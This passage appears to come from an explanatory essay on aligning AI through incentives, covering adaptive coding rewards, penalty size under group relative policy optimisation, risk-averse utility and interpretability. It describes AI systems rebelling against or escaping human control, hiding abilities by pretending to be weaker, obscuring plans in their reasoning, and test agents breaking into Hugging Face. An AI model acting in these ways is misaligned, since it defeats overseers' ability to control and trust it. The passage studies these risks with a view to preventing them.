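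The balance is also unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues kept adjusting the rewards. In their experiment, one model wrote a program or declined to, and a second model either accepted the program or wrote a test that it expected the program to fail. After each round of training, an algorithm chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently led to the highest scores. The researchers set the scoring at 1 point for a correct program, 0.1 for declining and −1 for a wrong program that the second model missed.

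The resulting model submitted wrong programs for 57 percent of 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. A model trained with a fixed reward did so for 84 percent, so the adaptive rewards reduced wrong programs by about 32 percent. On tasks more like those used in training, they reduced wrong programs by 52 percent compared with the best alternative.

The model achieved part of this by declining more often. The programs it submitted were more likely to be correct than the fixed-reward model's, but it solved fewer LiveCodeBench tasks overall and did worse on the researchers' own scale. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, using models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their experiment concerned frequent mistakes that a test could expose, so it does not show that adaptive rewards would prevent a rare disaster.

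### Penalties of any size

A developer can set penalties for an AI that are larger than any trader could pay. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat rewards for AI agents as free and unlimited, and show that this can greatly increase what a designer can achieve. For example, if several agents hold different beliefs about one another, a designer can in theory produce any outcome by scoring each agent's reports about the others. They present this result as a benchmark because current agents may not have such sophisticated beliefs.

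In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gans and Holden argue that the penalties were too small and the checks too predictable, and that OpenAI controlled both.

But a larger penalty does not always have a larger effect on training. Agarwal and colleagues used a common method called group relative policy optimisation. In its standard form, the method subtracts the average score for a group of attempts at the same task from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven attempts earn 10 points each, and a monitor catches the eighth breaking a rule. The calculation gives the same result whether the penalty is 10 points or 10 million, because the eighth attempt's distance from the average and the standard deviation grow in the same proportion.

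The developer can leave out the division, but a single very large penalty may then overwhelm everything else the model could learn from those attempts. So a developer can set a penalty of any size, but the training method limits its effect on the model.

### Changing the attitude to risk

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes changing an agent's preferences rather than its pay. Developers would train AI systems to value each additional dollar or unit of computing power less than the one before. Such a system would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have unintended goals, its developer could offer it a modest payment to cooperate, which it would prefer to a risky attempt to escape human control.

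The proposal recommends a specific form of caution, in which the value of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

A higher α means more caution. The value never exceeds 1, so even control of the whole universe is worth only slightly more to the AI than a moderate fortune. If q is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, p is the chance that people keep their promise to pay, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, the payment has to be above

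−(1/α) × ln(1 − q/p)

With α at 0.01 per dollar, q at 50 percent and p at 51 percent, this comes to just over $393, or about 10 cents a day at 10 percent annual interest. If the AI is 90 percent sure of payment, $81 is enough. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the promise.

The formula has no solution when q is as high as p, so payment cannot restrain an AI that is almost certain a rebellion would succeed. The proposal is meant for earlier, less powerful systems, which might help make later ones safe. It requires developers to make real payments so that the AI has reason to trust them. An overly cautious AI might also prefer a near-certain $10 from stealing to a 51 percent chance of earning $394.

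According to the proposal, a cautious AI need not be less useful, because a developer could pay it much as hedge funds pay their traders. Most of these traders are careful with their own money, so their employers design bonuses that push them towards the level of risk the employer wants.

That solution depends on knowing how cautious the agent is. Suppose an AI's results range from 0 to 100, and the developer pays it nothing for 0, about $60 for 50 and about $230 for 100. With α at 0.01, the AI is indifferent between a certain 50 and a coin toss between 0 and 100, as a developer who cares only about average results would want. But if the training failed and the AI valued every dollar equally, it would choose a 30 percent chance of 100 over a certain 50, though the gamble's average result is 30. The pay curve that corrects for caution has the same upward bend that makes a trader's bonus resemble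 an option.

An AI that is risk-averse about its own resources could still take hidden risks with other people's. A risk-averse trader prefers the steady bonuses from selling disaster insurance to occasional windfalls with the same average value, as long as someone else pays for the disaster. Risk aversion is therefore better suited to preventing an AI from rebelling, since the AI itself would lose everything if the rebellion failed, than to preventing this kind of hidden risk-taking.

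The proposal discusses several other objections.

- Someone else might offer the AI more money. A cautious AI would care more about which promise it trusted than about which was larger, so the developer would have an advantage if it had always paid.
- Training an AI to avoid risk might also make it timid or change its character in other ways. Developers would have to test for this.
- An AI that cared only about human welfare and was extremely cautious about it might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to cause human extinction to rule out something worse. The proposal therefore advises against combining this kind of caution with such a goal.

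The greatest uncertainty is whether caution learned from small gambles would extend to a chance of taking over the world. Developers cannot safely test that directly. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training models on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. In early experiments it reports, caution carried over imperfectly to much higher stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also found that training a model's general character could make it cautious in unfamiliar settings. Its models had 9 to 31 billion parameters, and it left open whether their preferences were consistent enough for developers to buy their cooperation.

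*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that leading models are already slightly cautious. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5 percent of a gamble's average value to avoid it at the lowest stakes, and about 15 percent at $10 million. Two smaller models with downloadable weights showed almost no caution at any scale. The proposal's example is far more extreme, since an AI with α at 0.01 would choose any certain sum above $69 over a coin toss for $10 million. Because the leading models' caution changes with the stakes, developers cannot assume that a model tested with small sums will treat large ones the same way.

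### Seeing positions

Penalties and deferred bonuses both depend on results, so they cannot reveal the risk of a disaster that has not happened. A list of a fund's positions can show that risk beforehand, as it would have with Oz's.

The closest AI counterpart to a list of positions is a record of what the model did. A developer who reads a coding agent's commands can see that it skips backups and forbid this before any customer loses data. This is much easier than estimating the rate of a one-in-a-million loss, and it works whether the agent is dishonest or has learned a bad habit. But somebody has to recognise that the missing backup matters, and evaluators who work inside AI companies face this difficulty too.

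A model's written reasoning resembles a trader's explanation of a position. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts, although OpenAI's experiment suggests that penalising such plans makes the reasoning less honest. Finance has no equivalent of a model's internal calculations. If researchers can work out what these calculations mean, inspecting them might reveal a motive that the model never writes down.

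A model by Bergemann and colleagues can help assess the value of such inspection. In it, an AI system has a bias that pulls its actions away from what the designer wants, and interpretability is how precisely the designer knows that bias. Good average alignment and good interpretability make each other more valuable. For example, suppose the loss from using the system is the square of its average bias plus the square of the designer's uncertainty about the bias, measured as a standard deviation, and the loss from doing without the system is 20.

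| Average bias | Uncertainty about the bias | Cost of using the system | Gain over doing without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 32 | None |
| 1 | 4 | 17 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 17 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 |

Making either improvement alone gains 3, but making both gains 18. On this view, a developer should not treat inspection as a substitute for better training.

Bergemann and colleagues also assume that a system can hide an ability but cannot fake one, whereas in Foster and Young's theorem a manager with no skill can copy a skilled one's record. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, if more capable systems are less biased, the designer can use tests of ability to decide how much freedom to give each system. If more capable systems are more biased, testing is futile because the systems the designer most needs to identify can pretend to be weaker. The designer then does best to impose the same limits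 on every system, as a bank might set one position limit for all its traders.

A developer might also pay a model to reveal its hidden goals. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that a cautious model would accept a modest payment for this and then spend the money on those goals. Researchers could then test their inspection methods by asking a team that did not know what the model had revealed to find the hidden goal from its internal calculations. If the team failed, the developer would have good reason to doubt a clean result from the same methods on another model.
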